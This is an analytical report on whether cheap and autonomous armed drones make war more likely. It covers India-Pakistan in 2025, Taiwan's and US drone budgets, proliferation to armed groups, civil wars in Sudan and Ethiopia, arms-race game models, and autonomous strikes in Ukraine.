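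Jason Lyall is concerned about governments that want to escalate. In an essay reprinted by Al Majalla, he argues that cheap armed drones tempt states to reopen long-deadlocked conflicts, especially if they think their advantage will be short-lived. He counted 20 countries with armed drones in 2020, up from eight in 2015. Of the next ten expected to get them, nine had long-running territorial disputes or were fighting internal wars. In a case like Azerbaijan's attack on Nagorno-Karabakh, his best example, restraint after a shootdown is irrelevant because the attacker has already chosen war.

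Lyall says that drones enable conflicts more than they cause them. Azerbaijan was the stronger side even without drones, so it might have attacked anyway. But a new weapon could influence a government that has a motive to attack and lacks only a good chance of winning.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The best test of these arguments so far is the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir with cruise missiles and other weapons, and Pakistan shot down several Indian jets, possibly four.

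Both sides then attacked each other with drones on a larger scale than they ever had before. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases in 15 places on the night of 7 May. India attacked Pakistani radars with drones the next day, and Pakistan launched drones and missiles at 36 places. By 10 May both were firing missiles at each other's military bases. A ceasefire that the United States helped arrange ended the fighting that evening.

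People who think drone incidents escalate less can cite the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds no evidence that either side sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. India says it lost no pilots, and total deaths on both sides were probably below 200. Drones let each government respond visibly every night without risking the capture of an airman, and India's air defences stopped most of the drones Pakistan sent.

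But the drone attacks did not stop the fighting from becoming more serious each day. The Stimson Center concludes that each side tried to calibrate its actions but was sometimes surprised by the other's, and probably mistook for escalation some responses that the other side thought proportionate. Woodhams and Borrie had warned of this misreading. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare* argues that drones helped both countries avoid turning immediately to crewed air power, but also lowered the threshold for using force and left commanders less time to decide. A drone near a nuclear site could look like preparation for a much bigger attack.

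India's and Pakistan's nuclear weapons make it hard to isolate the effect of drones. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) drew on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from both countries. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, so they took greater risks with conventional ones. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which both sides may feel freer to fight a small war if neither expects a nuclear one. Confidence that drones are a safe option could also lead states to take greater risks.

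The lost jets also fit the theory poorly. India had more reason to retaliate for them than for any drone, but it avoided confirming the losses, and the wrecks lay on its own side of the border. A government can therefore sometimes play down the loss of a crewed aircraft too, at least if the pilots survive and get home.

The evidence does not show whether the crisis would have been calmer or worse without drones. The exchanges of 8 and 9 May would have been harder to carry out, but jets might have crossed the border instead.

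### More incidents, each less dangerous

In a February 2026 talk, Lin-Greenberg described two opposing effects of drones: an "escalation control effect", which makes each incident less likely to escalate, and a "moral hazard effect", which produces more incidents. Whether drones make war between states more or less likely depends on which effect is larger.

In an invented example, two rivals have four incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. After they switch to drones, the chance per incident falls to 1 per cent, but the number of incidents rises.

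| | Incidents a year | Chance of war from each | Expected wars a year | Chance of at least one war in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 4 | 5% | 0.20 | 18.5% |
| Drones, modest increase | 12 | 1% | 0.12 | 11.4% |
| Drones, break-even | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 18.2% |
| Drones, large increase | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 26.0% |

The expected number of wars is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. The break-even condition is therefore:

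incidents with drones ÷ incidents without drones = risk per crewed incident ÷ risk per drone incident

Here each drone incident is a fifth as dangerous as a crewed one, so drones reduce the total risk only if they lead to fewer than five times as many incidents. If incidents tripled, war would be less likely than with crewed aircraft, even though the border would look much more violent.

The condition assumes that drones replace all the crewed flights. If the rivals still have two crewed incidents a year, those add 0.10 expected wars, and the break-even number of drone incidents falls from 20 to 10. This matters in Europe, where Russia still sends jets toward NATO airspace as well as drones.

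The calculation also assumes that later incidents are no more dangerous than earlier ones. Suppose instead that states lose patience, and every drone incident after the tenth in a year has a 3 per cent chance of leading to war. Twenty incidents would then produce 0.40 expected wars, twice the figure for crewed aircraft, and the break-even point would drop to about 13 incidents. Software that responds to an intrusion before anyone can identify the intruder could also raise the risk per incident.

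Nobody has measured how drones change the risk that an incident escalates or the number of incidents. The wargames show how often planners recommend strikes, not how often a shootdown leads to war, and Hung's comparison of countries with and without armed drones was too imprecise to detect even a large change in the number of crises. Counting incidents is easier than estimating the risk of each, and the number over NATO's eastern members has clearly risen since 2025. But most of those drones come from the war in Ukraine, and some are strays, so the rise doesn't show how many more incidents two countries at peace would have if they bought drones.

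## Would holding back make a country safer now that drones have spread?

A country cannot stop its rivals from buying drones by declining to buy them itself. Advocates of expansion conclude that restraint would leave it exposed, especially if it is the weaker side in a dispute. Critics answer that each purchase gives a neighbour a reason to buy drones too, and that the drone trade contributes to wars elsewhere.

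### Cheap mass against a larger enemy

Taiwan is the standard example in the case for expansion. China claims the island and has far more ships, aircraft and missiles. But an invasion fleet would have to cross a strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest and unload troops on a few suitable beaches, where its ships would be close together and hard to hide. Thousands of cheap drones along the coast could attack them there. To deter an invasion, Taiwan would only have to make China's leaders doubt that a landing could succeed. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to threatening to punish an attack afterwards.

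Cheap drones suit the task because they are hard to destroy in advance and easy to replace. A surprise missile attack could wreck an airfield, but an attacker would struggle to find tens of thousands of drones hidden in garages and tunnels. Losing a hundred of them kills no one and hardly weakens the defence. A Pentagon official made the wider case to the Senate Armed Services Committee, saying that older weapons are now vulnerable to cheap drones and that America's adversaries are expanding their drone industries at an alarming rate.

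How much a stock of drones deters an attacker depends heavily on how many would get through. In an invented example, Taiwan has 40,000 drones and needs ten hits to disable a landing vessel. The drones can disable 400 vessels if one in ten gets through, but only 40 if jamming and guns cut that to one in a hundred.

In 2026 Taiwan's government proposed buying 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 drone boats by the end of 2031. It said the plan could not wait, but the opposition, which controls parliament, rejected the NT$210 billion special budget in August, Reuters reported. Parliament instead passed the opposition's own bill by 60 votes to 50, which capped spending at NT$240 billion ($7.56 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56bn spending cap* (2026).

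The opposition's total is larger, but the money comes from the annual budget, at about NT$40 billion a year for six years. According to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, defence minister Wellington Koo had argued that firms will not build production lines without steady orders, which yearly budgets cannot guarantee. Focus Taiwan reported that the government now plans to spend NT$55.9 billion in 2027 on more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 drone boats. The average price is about US$43,000, so most of them cannot be the US$500 quadcopters that Ukraine buys by the million.

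Nobody has tested drones against a seaborne invasion, and China could instead blockade Taiwan from a distance or bombard it with missiles. Coastal drones would do little against either. China also makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could probably replace its losses faster than Taiwan. All this limits what drones can do for Taiwan, but it does not suggest that Taiwan would be safer without them.

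### What the United States plans to buy

The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, asked for much more money for drones in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It sought $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. The second sum includes one-way attack drones and uncrewed jets that would fly alongside fighters. Both sums also cover defences against drones.

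Most of the first sum was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. DAWG's budget would have risen from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget, and the rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In late November Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for such a bill, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

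The buildup will therefore probably be much smaller than the request. The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG will get about 7 per cent of what it asked for, though nearly 18 times its previous budget. The committee shares Koo's view of steady orders, complaining in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money discourages firms from investing, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them.

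The separate $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program buys small one-way attack drones made in the United States. The Pentagon originally planned to buy more than 300,000 in four rounds, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each (U.S. Army, 2025, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*). After the second round, it planned to buy about 60,000 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). By then, a lack of parts had slowed deliveries from the first round's winners (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The delays support one argument for buying early, which is that a country's factories may not be able to catch up if it waits for a crisis.

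### Can drones make a threat believable?

Deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat. In the traditional view, a threat is more believable when it is expensive to make. Moving an armoured division to a border shows that a government cares about the dispute, because a bluffing government would be reluctant to spend that much. Sending a drone shows much less, because it costs little and endangers none of the sender's troops.

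Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks this view doesn't fit long conflicts well. In a 2014 essay for the Hoover Institution, she suggested that signals requiring little sacrifice might coerce an enemy better than "boots on the ground". Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes her later research, which argues that in a war lasting years, the enemy mainly wants to know whether the other side will keep going. A government may lose the will to fight as its troops die abroad, but one using drones can continue with few losses. Zegart adds that precise weapons make punishment more certain and put nearly all the harm on the target.

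Suppose a state values winning a dispute at 60 points and loses 20 points for each year of a ground campaign, or 2 for each year of a drone campaign. An enemy who can hold out for four years can expect to outlast the ground campaign, because the state's losses would reach 80 points by then. Four years of drone strikes would lose it only 8 points, so the threat to continue is believable. But a state that valued the dispute at only 10 points would also accept that loss. The enemy can therefore infer from the drone campaign that the strikes may go on for years, but not whether the state would do more if they failed.

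Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States between 2015 and 2017. She concluded that expensive threats are less credible than theorists had assumed, and that governments can use drones to show resolve in a different way. The officers knew more about war than most survey respondents, but their governments had chosen them to study in America, and they were answering questions rather than advising a government under threat.

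Zegart also limits her claim to next-generation drones, essentially uncrewed fighter jets, used against a state that has no armed drones. She was not writing about Reapers or quadcopters, and she expected opponents to find countermeasures.

Research on armed groups is less encouraging. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises an article in which Grieco and Hutto conclude that drones are "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism". They accept that strikes do terrorists serious harm, but coercion also requires a clear demand and a believable promise to stop if the target complies. A man followed by a drone for weeks has little reason to think that changing his behaviour will save him.

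### Who has armed drones, and who sold them?

Zegart's argument concerns targets that lack armed drones, and such states are becoming rarer. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, 11 of them from China. In the same period the United States exported them to only one country.

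American exports were low partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement whose members limit sales of missiles and large drones. China is not a member. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the rules to ease exports of drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, such as the Reaper, according to Al Majalla's reprint of the essay.

*Who's prone to drone?* (2022), by the same three political scientists, analysed which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. It found that security threats such as terrorism only partly explained the pattern. A country's type of government made no significant difference until 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to seek and get armed drones, which the study attributes to China's entry into the market. States that sought higher status were also more likely to pursue them.

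These results suggest that an exporter is unlikely to stop the spread by acting alone, because buyers went to China instead. The finding about status is more favourable to restraint. If governments want armed drones partly because powerful states have them, powerful states might reduce demand by relying on them less. The study did not test this, and governments that have watched drones in Ukraine now have stronger reasons than prestige to want them.

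Turkey has since become Africa's main supplier. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts*, Turkey has made 32 sales agreements there, 28 of them since 2021. Nigeria, Algeria, Ethiopia and Morocco have made the most purchases from all suppliers combined. At least 31 African countries have military drones, though many of the drones are unarmed, and firms in nine countries make their own.

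Armed groups have acquired drones even faster than states. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, while the number of non-state groups that launched drone attacks rose from six to 91. Most of these groups do not need an arms exporter. A rebel engineer in Myanmar, for example, builds drones in a cave with a 3D printer and parts from Chinese commercial models. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Non-State #WarBots* (2017) recounts how Islamic State's small drones nearly stalled the offensive to retake Mosul in Iraq.

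Criminal groups also use drones. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). In Colombia, armed groups used drones in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, according to ACLED, which records political violence worldwide. These groups could still buy the same motors and cameras for their drones if the United States cancelled every Reaper.

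The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an American charity, used ACLED's data to estimate that drone attacks in conflicts rose from 4,525 in 2023 to 19,704 in 2024 (Just Security, *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians*, 2025). These counts must leave out or group together most individual drones, since Ukraine alone was using millions a year. Part of the rise may also reflect better reporting. But drone incidents that affected health care or aid deliveries also rose, from fewer than ten a year until 2022 to 84 in 2023 and 308 in 2024.

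### How cheap drones can start and prolong civil wars

Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones make civil wars more likely to begin, more likely to draw in foreign states and harder to end. Potential rebels have to consider whether they could survive against a government with aircraft. A military helicopter costs several million dollars, but a commercial drone costs a few hundred or a few thousand, so rebels can now afford some airpower of their own.

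Drones let foreign governments join another country's war at little risk, by supplying the aircraft or flying them. The argument that lower risk makes governments readier to use force therefore applies to other countries' wars too. Outside help tends to lengthen civil wars because it keeps the losing side fighting. Drones also make it harder to gather troops for an attack, as they have in Ukraine, so quick victories become rarer.

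Drones can also help a government spot a rebellion early or kill its leaders. In January 2024 Congo's army killed the intelligence chief of the M23 rebels with a drone strike, but a year later M23 captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu with Rwandan support that included drone strikes. Schwartz and colleagues base their argument on cases like this one and do not test statistically whether civil wars with drones last longer than similar wars without them.

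### Sudan and Ethiopia

In April 2023, civil war began in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Only the army had an air force. Foreign states then armed both sides despite a UN arms embargo. Schwartz and colleagues report that Iran sent the army Iranian-made drones and Egypt sent it Turkish-made TB2s, while the United Arab Emirates supplied the RSF with Chinese models. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

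Sudan had 264 of the 484 drone strikes recorded in Africa in 2024, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, and the army has carried out more than 90 per cent of recorded strikes in the country. Its drones helped it push the RSF out of the area around the capital, Khartoum, in late 2024 and 2025. The RSF used drones to hit places the army thought safe. In July 2024 one attack nearly killed the army's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, at a cadets' graduation ceremony. From September 2024 the RSF attacked El Fasher, the army's last big city in Darfur, with groups of drones, and it captured the city in October 2025.

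Each side therefore made large gains with the help of drones, and neither won. That fits the claim that drones prolong civil wars when both sides have foreign suppliers. But the RSF seized much of Khartoum and Darfur in 2023, when it used few drones, so it might have fought the army to a stalemate without them.

In Ethiopia's war of 2020 to 2022, only the government had drones. Forces from the northern region of Tigray advanced to within 200 km of the capital, Addis Ababa. The government counterattacked with drones from the UAE, Iran, Turkey and China, and the Tigrayans had few air defences. By late 2022 government forces had surrounded Tigray's capital, and Tigrayan leaders agreed to a ceasefire and to disarm. Eritrean troops also fought on the government's side, so drones were not the only reason for the government's success.

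Ethiopia's experience suggests that drones can shorten a civil war if only one side has them. Schwartz and colleagues think the drones arguably also made the government less willing to negotiate and added thousands of civilian casualties. Drones could both shorten a war and discourage negotiation, since a government that expects to win has less reason to compromise early.

One side in a conflict rarely remains the only one with drones. In February 2025 fighters from JNIM, an al Qaeda-linked coalition in the Sahel, reportedly used small drones to drop bombs made from plastic bottles on army positions in Djibo, Burkina Faso. The army had Turkish drones, but these work best against forces in the open and are less effective against guerrillas who hide among villagers. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren’t the Solution to Africa’s Security Crises* concludes that drones have not dramatically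 shifted the balance for African militaries, even as their governments keep buying more.

### The arms race as a game

Two rival states face a different problem, because each watches what the other buys. In this invented game, A and B each decide whether to build a large force of attack drones. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
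| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two rival countries both hold back from building drones, they save money and neither fears a sudden attack. If only one builds them, it gains power but has to pay for them, and its rival is exposed. If both build them, both pay and neither gains an advantage.

A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. A prefers to hold back if B does (4 against 3), but to build if B builds (2 against 0). If p is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 4p to A, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if 4p > p + 2, so A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back. Two states with no wish to fight can therefore end up arming out of fear. Anything that lets each see what the other is building can help, because it gives them better grounds for trust.

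Trust is not enough to sustain restraint if a surprise drone attack would bring large gains. Suppose that building alone scores 5 instead of 3. Each state now does better by building drones, whatever the other does, so both build and score 2, though both would prefer the 4 from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and to escape it the states need an agreement that penalizes cheating.

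Holding back on drones invites attack when a rival already wants something and sees force as only just worthwhile. Suppose a rival values an island at 100 points, gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking it and expects to lose 40 points attacking. The attack is worth 10 points on average (50 minus 40), so the rival attacks. If the defender's drones cut the chance of success to 40 per cent and raise the expected losses to 60 points, the attack is worth −20 and the rival does better by not attacking. A neighbour that never wanted the island would not have attacked anyway, and might see the drones as a reason to arm.

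The wait for drones can also be dangerous. If the rival can attack now for a gain of 10 points but expects a loss of 20 once the drones arrive, it has a reason to attack early. Slow deliveries lengthen the wait, which is another argument for having production lines ready before a crisis.

China has already built a large military, partly with the United States in mind, and would be unlikely to disarm because Taiwan bought fewer drones. Taiwan is therefore probably choosing between the game's two outcomes in which China builds, and holding back would leave it with the worse one. Taiwan's short-range coastal drones also pose little threat to Chinese cities, so they give China less reason to fear an attack than long-range drones would.

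The game offers little support for buying more Reapers to hunt militants. Al-Shabaab does not decide whether to acquire drones based on how many the United States has, and a larger Reaper fleet would not deter an invasion of the United States. A government can buy drones to defend a coast and still limit its strikes abroad without contradicting itself.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller conflicts also push the great powers to compete, because these conflicts let states test new weapons and spread them to others. They add that how this affects the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the weapons favour attack or defence.

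### Do defensive drones escape the dilemma?

Interceptor drones seem to avoid this problem, because they can protect a city without threatening another country's. Suppose A buys interceptors instead of attack drones and scores 3.5 if B holds back and 2.5 if B builds. Both scores are higher than A would get with attack drones (3 and 2). B's cities are as safe as before, so B has no new reason to arm.

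This works only if B believes that A will stay on the defensive. If interceptors could stop most of B's retaliation, A could attack at less risk, so they may worry B as much as a new weapon would. B may also find it hard to tell whether A is building for defence or attack, because a quadcopter that rams other drones can usually carry a bomb to a trench too, and the same factories and pilots can do both. Range is a better guide, since a drone that flies 20 km cannot reach a distant capital.

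Defences can also provoke better weapons, as when Russia answered Ukraine's interceptors with jet-powered drones. This suggests that interceptors might not end an arms race. Because the two countries were already at war, it does not show that interceptors would start one in peacetime.

Defences that cannot move are the least threatening. The Senate committee's bill includes $500 million for passive defences, which include nets and reinforced shelters. A rival has little reason to fear an aircraft shelter, though it may still fear the aircraft inside.

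## What changes when software selects the target?

Most of the drones that countries are racing to buy still need a person to choose their targets, though Russia and Ukraine are both testing drones whose software selects the target. Pilots still fly most drones in the war between them, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), but both armies have strong practical reasons to want more autonomy.

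### Why armies want autonomy

The most urgent reason is jamming. The military news site Trench Art reports that terminal guidance has largely solved this problem for Ukrainian units. Short-range first-person-view drones received it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The fixed-wing drones have since helped disrupt Russian supply lines more than 100 km behind the front, according to The Strategist, an Australian security publication.

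Drones with AI guidance often needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, according to a report by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher and former adviser to Ukraine's government, covered in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). At $500 a drone, the cost of a hit would fall from over $4,000 to $1,000 or less, plus the price of the extra computer.

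Much of this gain doesn't require an autonomous weapon, because a pilot can pick the target and leave only the last stretch of the flight to software. Letting software choose the target helps most when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, or when there aren't enough pilots.

Ukraine is short of soldiers at the front and already uses ground robots to fill gaps, but a first-person-view drone still takes up its pilot's attention for the whole flight. Suppose a country wants to send 40,000 drones against an invasion fleet, about as many attack drones as Taiwan plans to buy in 2027. If each pilot can fly three an hour, the country needs about 1,300 pilots to send them all in ten hours, and more than 13,000 to send them in one. A few dozen pilots could fly the same number over a year. A shortage of pilots therefore limits sudden mass attacks much more than steady fighting.

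Speed is another reason. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions, but that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow the decisions down. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, expects "battles between autonomous drones controlled by artificial intelligence", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. An army that expects its enemy to automate has a reason to automate first, even if it would prefer that neither side did.

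### How software recognises a target, and why it fails

Developers train recognition software on many labelled pictures of things such as tanks, lorries and empty fields, until it can tell them apart. In flight, the software scores how closely each object in the camera's view resembles the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. An autonomous weapon attacks if the score passes a cut-off that people set beforehand. The score does not show whether a tank's crew is trying to surrender, or whether a lorry is carrying shells or refugees.

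Even accurate software can choose mostly wrong targets if real ones are rare. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 1,000 other objects, and the software recognises 90 per cent of the tanks but mistakes 2 per cent of the other objects for tanks. It would attack 9 tanks and 20 other objects, so more than two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes, even though it classified about 98 per cent of the objects correctly. The same software would do far less harm on a stretch of front where nearly every vehicle belongs to the enemy. Raising the confidence score required for an attack would reduce the mistakes, but the drones would also miss more tanks.

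The error rates also apply only to scenes that resemble the training pictures. Snow, smoke, a net over a turret or an unfamiliar camera angle can change how a vehicle looks. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that seemed to find missiles with about 90 per cent accuracy. When the Air Force tried it on images taken from a different angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, *Defense One* reported. The program also assigned high confidence to its wrong answers, so a higher cut-off might not have helped much.

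An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which a sensor trained to detect people walking failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who tried to reach it. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

Recognition software has improved greatly since those tests, but a cheap drone cannot carry the computers that run the best models. Armies also keep changing their camouflage and decoys. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that AI drones need long testing before they can cope with different battlefields.

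People misidentify targets too, as American drone crews did in Syria in 2016 and in Kabul in 2021. The important question is whether people or software make more mistakes in the same conditions, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has published figures that would settle it. Software errors have an added danger because a thousand drones with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas two pilots may judge the same vehicle differently.

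### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told *New Scientist*. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without human approval.

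Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

The claim is plausible, but its only source is a man who works in the drone industry and may benefit from the publicity. He made it at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, but Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Even if the account is accurate, it provides little evidence of how well the software could tell soldiers from civilians, because the developer expected it to kill everyone in the chosen area.

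### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* reported in August that the drone had probably been choosing its own target. Operators had sent it to that station, and software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks was meant to pick the exact point of impact. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

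Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks on the city contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. This suggests that nobody was steering the drones, but a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need an antenna either. Stronger evidence comes from the unencrypted memory of the drone's computer, which Ukrainian experts say contained code showing what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

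Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the hardware in photographs was its product. But the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Journalists, including Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, described the drone as fully autonomous. It probably meets the ICRC's definition, since software matched objects to a profile. But people chose the petrol station, so they had much more control over where the attack would fall than the team near Bakhmut did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the final choice, but it leaves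 out their choice of the station.

It is also unclear whether a human pilot would have spared the three victims. The known failure was in steering around a building, and nobody has reported that the software mistook a person for a tank. A pilot might have seen people sheltering and turned away, or hit the propane and killed more people. The decision to attack a petrol station in a city put civilians in danger before the software chose anything.

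### How common is it?

Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Turkish drones used in Libya may have killed people earlier, but the UN report on them did not make clear whether they had, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021).

Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea with software that selects targets independently. By late August nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

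Drones that select their own targets are still a tiny part of the war. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 105,800 successful drone strikes in January and 200,218 in June, Hodunova reported. If autonomous drones had carried out 100 of the June strikes, they would have accounted for about one in 2,000. Meduza reports that both armies use machine vision on a large scale only to guide drones on their final approach to a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that AI typically performed parts of an attack rather than finding, selecting and hitting targets unaided.

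The documented cases probably understate the number of attacks, because an autonomous drone may leave no radio signal, video or operator's log, and its wreckage often burns. Neither government gains much from admitting to such an attack. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on a battlefield within a few years. The two armies already launch thousands of drones a day, so this would not require a large change in production.

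### Does autonomy make force easier to choose?

The usual argument about the threshold for the use of force concerns danger to pilots, which remote piloting has already removed. Autonomy can go further and remove the need for pilots.

In the earlier invented example, a leader approved a drone strike on a camp if the expected benefit exceeded 14 points, with 6 for fuel and weapons and 8 for foreign protest. Suppose autonomy cuts the 6 points to 3 by saving on staff. The threshold falls only to 11. If people abroad object more strongly to killing by machine, and the points for protest rise from 8 to 12, the threshold rises to 15 even with the savings. Autonomy could make a leader slightly more or less willing to approve a single strike.

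Autonomy could have a much larger effect on the number of strikes. Suppose 50 targets a month pass the leader's test, but there are only enough crews to attack 20. Autonomy could raise the total to 50 without changing that test. Crew shortages have limited drone operations before. In 2015 the US Air Force cut its daily Predator and Reaper patrols from 65 to 60 because crews were leaving faster than it could train new ones.

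Besides pilots, the American campaigns needed analysts to find and identify each target, and a drone that can fly itself does not supply that intelligence. AI may reduce the need for analysts as well. CSIS reports that it replaces 99 per cent of human labour in some Ukrainian analysis of sound and text. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the broader concern that AI lets one motivated person do what used to take a team with large resources. An armed group might then be able to launch a mass attack without recruiting and training hundreds of pilots.

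The survey experiments described earlier covered drones that people fly, so they offer little evidence about weapons that select their own targets. Research on autonomous weapons has mostly measured whether the public accepts them. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries, published in 2021, 61 per cent of respondents opposed their use. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 study that Americans' opposition weakened when they read that the weapons would protect US troops. Neither study tested whether having such weapons makes people more willing to start a war.

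### An army that cannot refuse

Leaders also need people who will carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd with remotely piloted drones still needs a few loyal operators, but might not need any with autonomous weapons.

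Refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however. Soldiers and militias have carried out many massacres, and the American boat strikes went ahead although a senior military lawyer reportedly thought they were illegal. Even autonomous drones need people to load, launch and repair them, some of whom could refuse. But a technician who prepares a drone may not know whom it will attack, while a pilot can see the people on the screen.

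Software could in principle block an order too. Developers could program a drone not to attack near a hospital, and it would follow that rule even when a frightened or angry soldier might not. The rule would constrain a general who cannot alter the software, but probably not a government that controls the people who write it. No documented case shows a government using autonomous drones to get around soldiers who refused an order, so the concern that one might do so rests on reasoning about incentives.

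### Escalation at machine speed

Many writers compare the risk of rapid escalation between autonomous weapons to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales faster than people could understand what was happening. An exchange helped to end the fall by stopping trading in one key contract for five seconds, but no similar institution can pause two hostile armies.

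In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer imagine two swarms of drones operating close together during a crisis. If one side waits for a person to approve its response, it may lose its drones before the order arrives, so both sides have a reason to let software react at once. One swarm might then misread a glint of sunlight as a missile launch and fire. The other would respond to a real attack, and the two could be fighting before either government knew that the first shot was a mistake.

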